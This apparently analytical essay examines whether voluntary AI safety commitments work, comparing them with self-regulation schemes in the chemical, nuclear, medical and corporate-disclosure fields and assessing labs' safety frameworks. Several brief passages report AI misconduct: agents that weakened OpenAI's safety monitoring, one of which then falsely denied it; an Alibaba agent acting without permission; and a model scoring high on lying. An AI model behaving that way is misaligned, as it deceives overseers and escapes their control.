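This suspicion is most reasonable when a company gives up little by issuing a warning. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, they would do so only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither promised to go first or defined what would trigger a pause. A company could make such a statement whether it wanted a pause or expected never to face one.

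The suspicion is less plausible for incident reports. A company that reports a break-in gives regulators and the victim's lawyers something specific to investigate, and the victim can contradict a false account. The regulatory argument also depends on which rules a company supports. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which burdens large developers like Anthropic far more than start-ups.

People who dismiss every warning as marketing weaken the incentive to give honest ones, because a company that admits a serious failure gets blamed for the failure and gets no credit for admitting it.

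### How unravelling can run backwards

In the original unravelling argument, each lab that publishes makes the labs that stay silent look worse. If publishing attracts enough criticism, the process can reverse. Each lab that stops publishing then makes silence look better and leaves the labs that still publish to face more of the criticism.

In the earlier example of five labs with scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, suppose the best three publish. Outsiders credit each of the two silent labs with 20, the average of their scores. Now suppose critics and investigators concentrate on labs that publish, and this attention takes 96 points in total from those labs, split equally among them.

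Each of the three labs loses 32 points. The lab with 50 keeps only 18, less than the 20 it could get by staying silent, so it goes silent. The average for the silent labs rises to 30, and the two remaining labs now lose 48 points each. The lab with 70 keeps 22, so it goes silent too. That raises the silent average to 40 and leaves the best lab facing all 96 points of criticism, which would put it at −6. It also goes silent, and outsiders then credit each of the five labs with 50.

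This collapse happens because the labs that publish share a fixed amount of criticism. If each of them lost 32 points regardless of how many others published, only the lab with 50 would stop. Real criticism probably falls between these cases. Reporters and regulators have limited time, so a company that reports an incident alone is likely to get more attention than one of ten that report together.

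Incident reports can make a careful lab look worse than a careless one, because a company has to look for misconduct before it can report any. Suppose a careful lab has 10 incidents in a year and detects eight, while a careless one has 40 and detects four. If both report everything they find, the careful lab looks twice as bad. It could improve its public record by monitoring its models less, but that would make them more dangerous.

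Graders can reduce this penalty by crediting the report separately from the incident. The AI Safety Index already partly does this, with one indicator for a company's record of harm and its response, and another for whether it reports serious incidents to governments and other companies. Reviewers criticised Alibaba over an AI agent that had acted without permission, but credited it with handling the problem properly and being open about its model's tendency to misbehave. Alibaba got a C- for current harms, better than Meta's D-.

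So far, the companies that reported incidents haven't stopped disclosing them. On 20 October 2026, days after the FTC confirmed its subpoenas, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

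## What happened in other industries

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and drug companies came under pressure to join voluntary schemes long before AI companies did, so researchers have had time to measure what members did after joining. Five such schemes differ in who joined, who checked on members, what happened to companies that stayed out or broke the rules, and how much members changed their conduct.

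### Chemicals: the dirtier companies joined

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans turned against the chemical industry, including companies with good records. The share with a favourable view of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries, like this one, that people already distrusted.

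The main American trade association for chemical makers launched Responsible Care in October 1989. The scheme consisted of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Members had to adopt it, but companies didn't have to join the association, and most didn't. Of the roughly 1,500 companies that King and Lenox studied, 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were mostly large companies, and together they owned about a third of the plants.

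The codes prescribed procedures and left the results to each company. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much, and King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year, and nobody outside had to verify it. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent violators but had never done so.

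To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

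Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Anyone who took membership as a sign of good conduct would have been wrong on average. King and Lenox had expected this, because a heavier polluter has more to gain from a scheme that makes members look alike. They compare such a scheme to a smoke screen and to insurance, since after an accident a member can argue that it was following accepted practice.

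Members' scores then improved by 0.045 standard deviations a year less than those of non-members of similar size and initial pollution (a standard deviation measures how much plants of the same kind differ). After 1990, non-members cut their total emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members cut theirs only about 2 points faster.

The main objection is that members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture, such as reporting their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox tried to deal with this by comparing each company with itself over time. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, partly because this method relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They concluded that membership probably hadn't helped, and were more cautious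 about claiming it had done harm.

King and Lenox's results also suggest that Responsible Care may have improved non-members' conduct more than members', perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, suspicion led those companies to pollute less, while membership protected the others from the same pressure. But King and Lenox didn't measure critics' attention, so this is only a possible explanation.

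The industry later tightened the scheme. Industry representative Terry Yosie told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the old codes had been replaced with a modern management system and that a compulsory security programme with outside verification had been added. In 2005 Responsible Care introduced outside monitoring more generally. Berliner and Prakash report in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (2014) that Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found in 2013 that members then began to pollute less than non-members. The association had also changed its management rules, so outside monitoring may not explain all of the improvement. This is still some of the best evidence on outside checks, because the industry and the pledge's name stayed the same.

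### Nuclear power: secret grades and a shared bill

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year to inspect their own plants. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

No law required utilities to join INPO, but a utility would find it very hard to run a reactor without it. Nuclear power blogger Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. Utilities also had a financial reason to want their rivals inspected. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators contribute to compensation if an accident costs more than the owner's insurance covers. If the excess were $5 billion and 100 reactors shared it equally, operators would owe $50 million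 per reactor, even if the accident happened at another utility's plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise attributes INPO's authority partly to the utilities' recognition that any one of them could affect all the others.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experienced operators to watch how a nuclear plant runs. It gives each plant a confidential grade from 1 to 5, which can affect the plant's insurance premium. According to Claims Journal (2010), chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those whose plants did poorly have to answer for the results. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

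A bad grade can also have consequences outside INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. After the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO wrote to the owner that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left.

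American reactors became much more reliable, producing 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told E&E News that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

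Every utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Rees's book is a detailed case study, but it can't separate INPO's effect from that of the stricter federal rules that followed Three Mile Island. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group NEI, lists several causes, including the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff. Output is also only an indirect measure of safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed for years.

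Critics have also worried that INPO gave the NRC an excuse to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had given in to industry pressure and left the industry to regulate itself.

The public learns almost nothing from INPO. Every utility belongs, so membership doesn't show which plants are good, and the grades are secret. When a campaign group sued to see INPO reports that the NRC held, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could keep them confidential. INPO may therefore have made plants safer without helping outsiders tell which ones were safe. Secrecy probably makes utilities more willing to be frank with inspectors, but the public then has to trust INPO and the NRC to act on what they find.

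### Medicine: journals could demand registration but not results

Drug companies and researchers could once run several trials of a treatment and publish only those that went well. Registration makes this harder. Before a trial begins, its organisers record in a public database that it exists, how it is designed and what main outcome they plan to measure.

Registration of clinical trials was largely voluntary until September 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would refuse to publish unregistered trials. Trials starting in July 2005 or later had to be registered before enrolling patients, and those already under way had until 13 September 2005. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that companies and researchers resisted at first because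 they feared extra work and damage to competition.

They gave in quickly. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, grew from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October, a rise of 73 per cent, according to a count by Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who worked there. Registrations on a Japanese register also peaked around the September deadline, which *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* attributes mainly to the editors' announcement. But registrations there then fell below 40 a month and stayed at that level for about two and a half years. They rose rapidly only from April 2009, when national ethics guidelines began to require registration.

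These counts have no comparison group, but the timing is hard to explain in any other way. A more serious objection is that registering a trial is different from reporting it honestly. In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues checked 323 trials in leading medical journals. They found that 28 per cent weren't registered and fewer than half had registered a clear main outcome before the trial ended. Of those that had, 31 per cent published a different main outcome from the one registered. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* reports that 39 per cent of a wider sample of published trials were apparently unregistered, so some editors evidently weren't enforcing their own rule.

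The editors also had no power over a company that didn't want to publish, since all they could do was reject papers. Ross and colleagues sampled 677 registered trials that had finished by 2007 and found published results for only 46 per cent. Some of the rest may have been published later, since medical papers take time.

In 2007 Congress required sponsors to report the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials due to report under the law. In *The Lancet* in 2020, they found that 41 per cent had reported on time and 36 per cent, about 1,500 trials, had not reported at all. Regulators could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had never done so. The editors' voluntary rule had a penalty that researchers cared about, and it probably changed behaviour more in its first months than this law did.

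Registration may still have made published research more honest. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one American government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when all the trials were publicly registered before they began, only 2 of 25 did. Researchers who had registered their main outcome could no longer pick whichever result looked best. But later trials may also have found fewer benefits because earlier researchers had already found the most effective treatments.

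A register also makes silence more informative. Once a trial is on a public register and its end date has passed, outsiders know that a result should exist, so they have less reason to give a silent company the benefit of the doubt. AI developers could do the same by registering a safety evaluation before they run it. Outsiders could then distinguish a lab that published nothing from one that hadn't done the test, though a lab could still avoid suspicion by not registering. The journals closed that gap for trials by making registration a condition of publication.

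### Carbon disclosure: a large penalty that is hard to explain

The Carbon Disclosure Project, now called CDP, sends large companies a questionnaire about their greenhouse gas emissions on behalf of institutional investors. During the years that Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014), in *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*, studied, American companies were generally free to ignore it. Matsumura and colleagues collected the responses of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for 2006 to 2008. Counting each company once a year gave them 1,443 cases:

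| Response to the questionnaire | Share |
|---|---|
| Answered and let CDP publish the answers | 38% |
| Answered, but only for investors to see | 13% |
| Gave partial information instead | 14% |
| Declined or didn't respond | 35% |

More than a quarter of the responses were a compromise between openness and silence. Companies were more likely to publish their emissions if more of their industry did, which fits the idea that staying silent becomes harder as peers disclose. The pattern could also arise because companies in the same industry face similar costs and benefits.

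Matsumura and colleagues first estimated how investors valued emissions, adjusting for companies' choice of whether to disclose them. Each additional tonne was associated with a $212 lower market value, or roughly $230 million for the median company that disclosed, which emitted about 1.07 million tonnes. They then matched companies that disclosed with companies that didn't but looked equally likely to, based on size, industry, income, environmental ratings and other characteristics. The median value of the companies that disclosed was about $2.3 billion higher. Matsumura and colleagues interpret this difference as a penalty for not disclosing, in addition to the penalty for emissions.

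That gap seems too large to be only an adverse inference about emissions. At $212 a tonne, investors would have had to assume that a silent company emitted nearly 11 million tonnes more than a similar company that disclosed, a difference ten times the median discloser's total. Investors may have taken silence as a sign of poor management in general. Or the companies that disclosed may have been better run in ways that the matching missed, and so would have been worth more even without disclosing. The estimated gap in average value also depends heavily on the method, ranging from about $5 billion to almost $14 billion.

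The problem is that nobody could see what the silent companies emitted. Griffin, Lont and Sun estimated those emissions with a statistical model and found that higher emissions went with lower company value whether or not a company disclosed them, according to a summary by the Australian School of Business (2014). Investors can apparently estimate a power company's emissions reasonably well without its help. *Disclosure effects, carbon emissions and corporate value* (2014) used better data, because more than 1,000 Japanese companies had to report their emissions to the government. Disclosure to CDP still went with a higher market value, especially among heavy emitters. This makes a penalty for silence more plausible, although well-run companies may have been more willing to disclose.

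Companies can also disclose selectively, by reporting many minor impacts and leaving out the serious ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) measured this for 4,750 companies in 45 countries. If a company reports eight of its ten kinds of environmental impact, but the other two cause 90 per cent of the damage, it looks 80 per cent transparent when it has disclosed only 10 per cent of the harm. They found that the most damaging companies disclosed less selectively than others, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. This is probably because critics would notice what they had left out. The measure relies on a data firm's estimates of the damage, which may be wrong for individual companies.

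None of these studies shows that CDP reduced emissions. Investors can value disclosure highly even if companies don't pollute less, just as customers' interest in restaurant hygiene cards didn't prove that food had become safer. There is better evidence that a compulsory rule reduced emissions. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions from 2013, Downar and colleagues found that those emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

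### The UN Global Compact: expulsion for missing paperwork

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to respect human rights and labour standards and protect the environment. It later added a principle against corruption. A company joins by having its chief executive write a letter supporting the principles. It must then report on its progress each year, but the Compact doesn't verify the reports. The founders wanted members to learn from one another, and the Compact's director, Georg Kell, said in 2010 that they had deliberately made it easy to join. Critics call the result "bluewashing", after the colour of the UN flag.

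Berliner and Prakash tested whether membership changed conduct at 2,950 large American companies between 2000 and 2010. They used ratings that count a company's "strengths" and "concerns". A company could earn most strengths cheaply, for example by adopting a human rights policy or a recycling programme. But it usually had to change how it operated to remove a concern, such as hazardous waste or labour abuses among its suppliers.

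The study compared the change in each member's ratings after it joined with the change at non-members over the same period. If a member's concerns rose from 1 to 2 while those of non-members rose from 0.3 to 0.5, this method would attribute an increase of 0.8 to joining. Compared with non-members, members gained an average of 1.1 more strengths, which were cheap to earn, but also 0.5 more concerns, which were costly to avoid.

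Only 42 of the 2,950 companies were members, so a few badly behaved ones could have had a large effect. Companies might also have joined because they expected trouble. Berliner and Prakash tried to rule this out by matching members with similar non-members, and by using the number of other companies in the same industry that had joined to predict membership. Concerns still rose in every version of the analysis. But the second method could mislead if campaigners attacked a whole industry, because more of its companies might then join the Compact and more might get bad ratings, even if joining had no effect. Members may also have attracted more scrutiny, so that analysts found more to criticise. Berliner and Prakash found signs of closer scrutiny for strengths but not for concerns. The study is fairly convincing evidence that membership didn't make these companies better, but weaker evidence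 that it made them worse.

The UN Global Compact removes members that repeatedly fail to report. It had delisted 1,005 companies by October 2009, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*. *The delisting dilemma* reports that of the more than 13,000 companies that had joined by the end of 2014, only 8,300 were still active. *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* used the records of 15,853 companies and found that small companies and late joiners were more likely to leave. Late joiners may have signed mainly because others had, and so cared less about staying.

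When the UN Global Compact listed a company as having failed to report, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.6 per cent over five trading days, after adjusting for overall market movements, according to *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $160 million in market value. Some of those companies may already have been in trouble, which would explain both the missing report and the fall in share price.

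This penalty applies only to companies that join and then don't report, so it resembles Han and colleagues' rule of punishing broken promises instead of refusals to make them. But the Compact expels even careful members that miss their reporting deadlines, and a member that harms its workers can stay if it reports on time. Nobody seems to have shown that the expulsions improved the conduct of the remaining members. Berliner and Prakash couldn't test this because only four of the companies in their study had been delisted.

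### What separated the schemes that worked

Responsible Care appears twice in this comparison because its results changed after it introduced outside monitoring.

| Scheme | Who joined | Cost of staying out | Who checked | What happened to violators | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | About 160 mostly large companies | Low | Members themselves | No expulsions | Slower improvement than at non-members |
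| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Members of the trade association | Low | Outside monitors | Risk of failing an outside check | Less pollution than at non-members |
| INPO | Every US nuclear utility | Very high | Experienced operators | Pressure from peers, sometimes the regulator | Large improvement, but no non-members for comparison |
| Trial registration | Most researchers seeking publication in leading journals | No publication there | Editors, unevenly | Rejection, if editors noticed | Many more registrations, but many missing results |
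| CDP | About two thirds of the S&P 500, at least in part | Possibly a lower market value | Often nobody | No formal penalty | Effect on emissions unclear |
| Global Compact | More than 13,000 companies | Low | Nobody | Expulsion for not reporting | No improvement on costly problems |

High membership doesn't explain why some voluntary programs worked better than others. The Global Compact attracted thousands of companies and seems to have achieved little, while Responsible Care improved without having to recruit the rest of the industry. Pressure to join mattered most in nuclear power, where it brought every utility, including the careless ones, under inspection. Without the inspections, the same pressure would only have gotten every utility to join.

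The schemes with the best results had checks by people who could see what members were doing. These people, whom King and Lenox call "informed outsiders", need enough access to judge a company and enough independence to report what they find. INPO's inspectors only partly fit this description, because they don't work for the plant they are grading but the utilities pay for INPO. Outside checks don't guarantee success. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires outside audits. Berliner and Prakash cite one study that found it improved American plants' compliance with clean air law and another that found British sites that adopted it did no better with regulators.

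Someone also has to be able to act on a bad result. A trade association is poorly placed to do this, because it depends on its members for money and competition law limits how far companies can punish one another. INPO was backed by the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The journals could themselves refuse to publish. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly writes that effective schemes rely on impartial evaluation and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that they need a way to change their rules as they grow.

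Companies also tended to do what the scheme could penalise them for not doing. Journals refused to publish unregistered trials, which led to registrations, but many results still went unreported. The Global Compact expelled companies for failing to file reports, which gave the rest a reason to file them whether or not they treated workers better.

A shared reputation can't replace these conditions. After Bhopal, chemical companies knew that one firm's accident could hurt them all, as nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. But King and Lenox point out that an industry worried about its reputation can try to change public opinion without fixing the underlying problem. That was less of an option for nuclear utilities, which would have to help pay for the next accident whatever the public thought of them.

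Five schemes are too few to prove that these conditions are necessary, and the evidence of cause and effect is weakest for INPO, the best-known success. The change in Responsible Care deserves more weight because members and non-members can at least be compared before and after it.

### Where AI differs

AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. The heads of the leading American developers could all meet in one small room, so embarrassment among peers could influence them. But a small industry is hard to study. King and Lenox could detect a small difference because they had data on thousands of plants. With five AI companies inside a scheme and five outside, the two groups would have to differ by about two standard deviations for an ordinary statistical test to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers might therefore be unable to distinguish a scheme that made AI companies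 considerably safer from one that did nothing.

They would also struggle to find something to measure. Chemical plants must report how many pounds of each substance they release, and nuclear plants have decades of records of unplanned shutdowns. AI companies mostly choose their own safety tests and change them from one model to the next. The worst harms people fear from AI haven't happened. Even for chemicals, King and Lenox avoided using accidents as a measure, because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company. Without a common measure, even well-meaning outsiders, such as the auditors promised under the September 2026 accord, may have to judge whether a company followed its own procedures. The early Responsible Care codes also covered procedures.

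AI companies compete far more fiercely than nuclear utilities did, so one that delays a model might lose customers to a rival. When Rees studied INPO, most utilities could shut a plant for repairs without that risk because regulation protected them from competition. AI companies also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, so a developer doesn't automatically pay part of the bill for a competitor's accident.

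Rivalry between countries weakens the threat of government action against AI companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close an American reactor without worrying that a Chinese utility would take over its customers. American officials who consider holding back an AI model have to worry that Chinese developers will get ahead, and Chinese officials have the same worry about American developers. Companies know this, so they may doubt that a government would carry out its threat.

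Of the five schemes, trial registration worked best across national borders. Researchers in Japan and the United States responded to the same deadline because they wanted to publish in the same journals. A comparable gatekeeper for AI would have to control something that developers in rival countries all need, such as computing power or access to large business customers. Cloud providers could refuse to host a model whose developer hadn't registered its safety tests. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run the largest clouds, also develop AI models, so they would be enforcing the rule against themselves as well as their competitors.

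## What AI companies did after they signed

Large AI companies have published evidence that they did most of what they promised the White House in 2023, while most smaller signatories have published much less. Sixty per cent of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments produced the safety framework they had promised, and those frameworks leave most of the hard decisions to the companies. Whether this amounts to hollow compliance depends partly on what the companies would have done without signing, which is very hard to find out.

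### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage of the text. For the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, for example, they asked whether the company offered such rewards and whether its reward programme covered AI systems. Two researchers separately answered the 30 questions for each company. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

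The scores are based only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not on leaks or news reports. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, though it may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct. Like the AI Safety Index, the scores involve an adverse inference from silence.

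| Company | Joined | Frontier Model Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% |
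| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

The average was 53 per cent. (The article's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37 per cent each, but only the higher figures from its detailed results fit the averages it reports.)

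The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 66 per cent and averaged 74.4, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7. Membership earned credit on one question, about belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but that question was worth only 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the gap. The Forum also publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, which may have helped its members.

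Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. This is largely the same gap as the one between Forum members and non-members, since six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the September average. It is a poor test case because most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, but its score does not support the idea that signing early explains the higher average.

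### Why later signatories scored lower

Lack of time explains little, because the September group had more than fifteen months before the scoring, only about two months fewer than the July group. Apple had five months, which may partly explain its very low score.

A poor fit between the promises and a company's business probably explains more. All sixteen companies signed nearly the same text, so some that largely don't develop models promised to protect model weights. But a poor fit could also raise a score. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, eight of them because they had no models that produced either. Without that commitment, the average score for all sixteen companies falls from 53 to 47 per cent.

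The later signatories may also have cared less about the promises and signed mainly because their rivals had. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because a reluctant signatory and one whose business had little to do with the promises would both have published little. The September group had, if anything, promised more, since its text covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best one, whereas the July text covered only models beyond the industry frontier.

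### Which promises the companies kept

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on new models | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

Companies did best on promises that already served their interests. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. All sixteen got credit for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. Six companies had published no adequate evidence of red-teaming, the first promise on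 the list.

The low score for protecting model weights is harder to interpret, because a company that describes its security in detail may help thieves. Still, for each of the three questions, at least one company publicly met the standard, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

Some companies had already claimed to have kept their promises. Meta said it had met the promise on sharing information by publishing material about its models, although Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was public. Salesforce cited a programme that rewarded people for reporting flaws but didn't specify that it covered AI systems. These are fairly clear examples of hollow compliance, since both companies presented something they did for everyone, or for other products, as fulfilling a specific promise.

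### Delivery on the Seoul commitments

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, is easier to check. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed days before that deadline, bringing the number of signatories to twenty, according to MLex (2025).

METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. One of them, xAI's, was a draft made up largely of placeholders. According to Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published a fuller version in August, six months late. At most eleven of the twenty signatories therefore had a finished framework by the deadline.

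A year later, in March 2026, Williams and Freund still counted twelve companies with frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The eight signatories without one included all three Chinese companies, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had a framework, compared with two of the four that joined at the last minute. With only four late signatories, that difference could easily be due to chance.

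The frameworks that do exist got low scores in a 2025 assessment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere 8, and the median was 18. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent.

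Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such a demanding standard would make almost any young industry look bad. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best existing provision on each criterion. Each of those provisions came from a company that had already agreed to it, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain the low scores. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. Smaller developers might have found better practices that the leaders could learn from, or they might find it easier to promise things that nobody expects them to need soon.

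These marks are for the text alone, so a company that ignores its detailed document can outscore a careful company with a short one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it was often unclear whether companies followed their frameworks. Only Anthropic and G42 stood out for promising to have outsiders check, and Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed the right procedures.

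### How a policy can be kept apart from the work

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because society expects them to, whether or not the rules help. When a rule gets in the way, an organisation can keep the rule and carry on working as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. An organisation that does this tends to leave its goals vague, avoid inspection and rely on everyone's good faith. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie, since the people who wrote the policy may believe in it while those who release the product seldom have to consult it.

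Vague thresholds make decoupling easy. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also hedged their commitments to pause, with phrases such as "may consider". Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that its model did not cross the threshold if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

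xAI shows what can happen when a threshold is precise. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, with a score of 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just within the limit. The number didn't stop the first release, but it allowed outsiders to see that xAI had made an exception. That autumn, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), xAI nevertheless reported that it had put most of its framework into practice.

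Companies can also decide when to test. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released an improved version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that people used it for a week before they could read about its risks.

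Finally, companies can rewrite the policy. Google DeepMind's second framework set a threshold for AI that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The third version refers only to "historical rates", without giving a number or period. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. Internal practice could have stayed the same or even improved, but outsiders could not tell.

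### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to one of its designers, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was tied so closely to the company's releases that it put pressure on the tests.

Under the policy, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, and to pause if it couldn't. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. But Anthropic chose the tests, interpreted them and stood to lose from a bad result.

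Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compared it with its predecessor:

- **Dropped:** The commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also no longer promises to make an "affirmative case" that it has dealt with the risks once a model can do the work of a junior researcher.
- **Weakened:** Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing model weights. This became a recommendation for the whole industry.
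- **Kept:** The safeguards already in place against chemical and biological weapons.
- **Added:** A report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, a public list of safety goals, and a promise to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had shown little interest in safety. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that concluded that protection against the most capable state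 hackers was "currently not possible".

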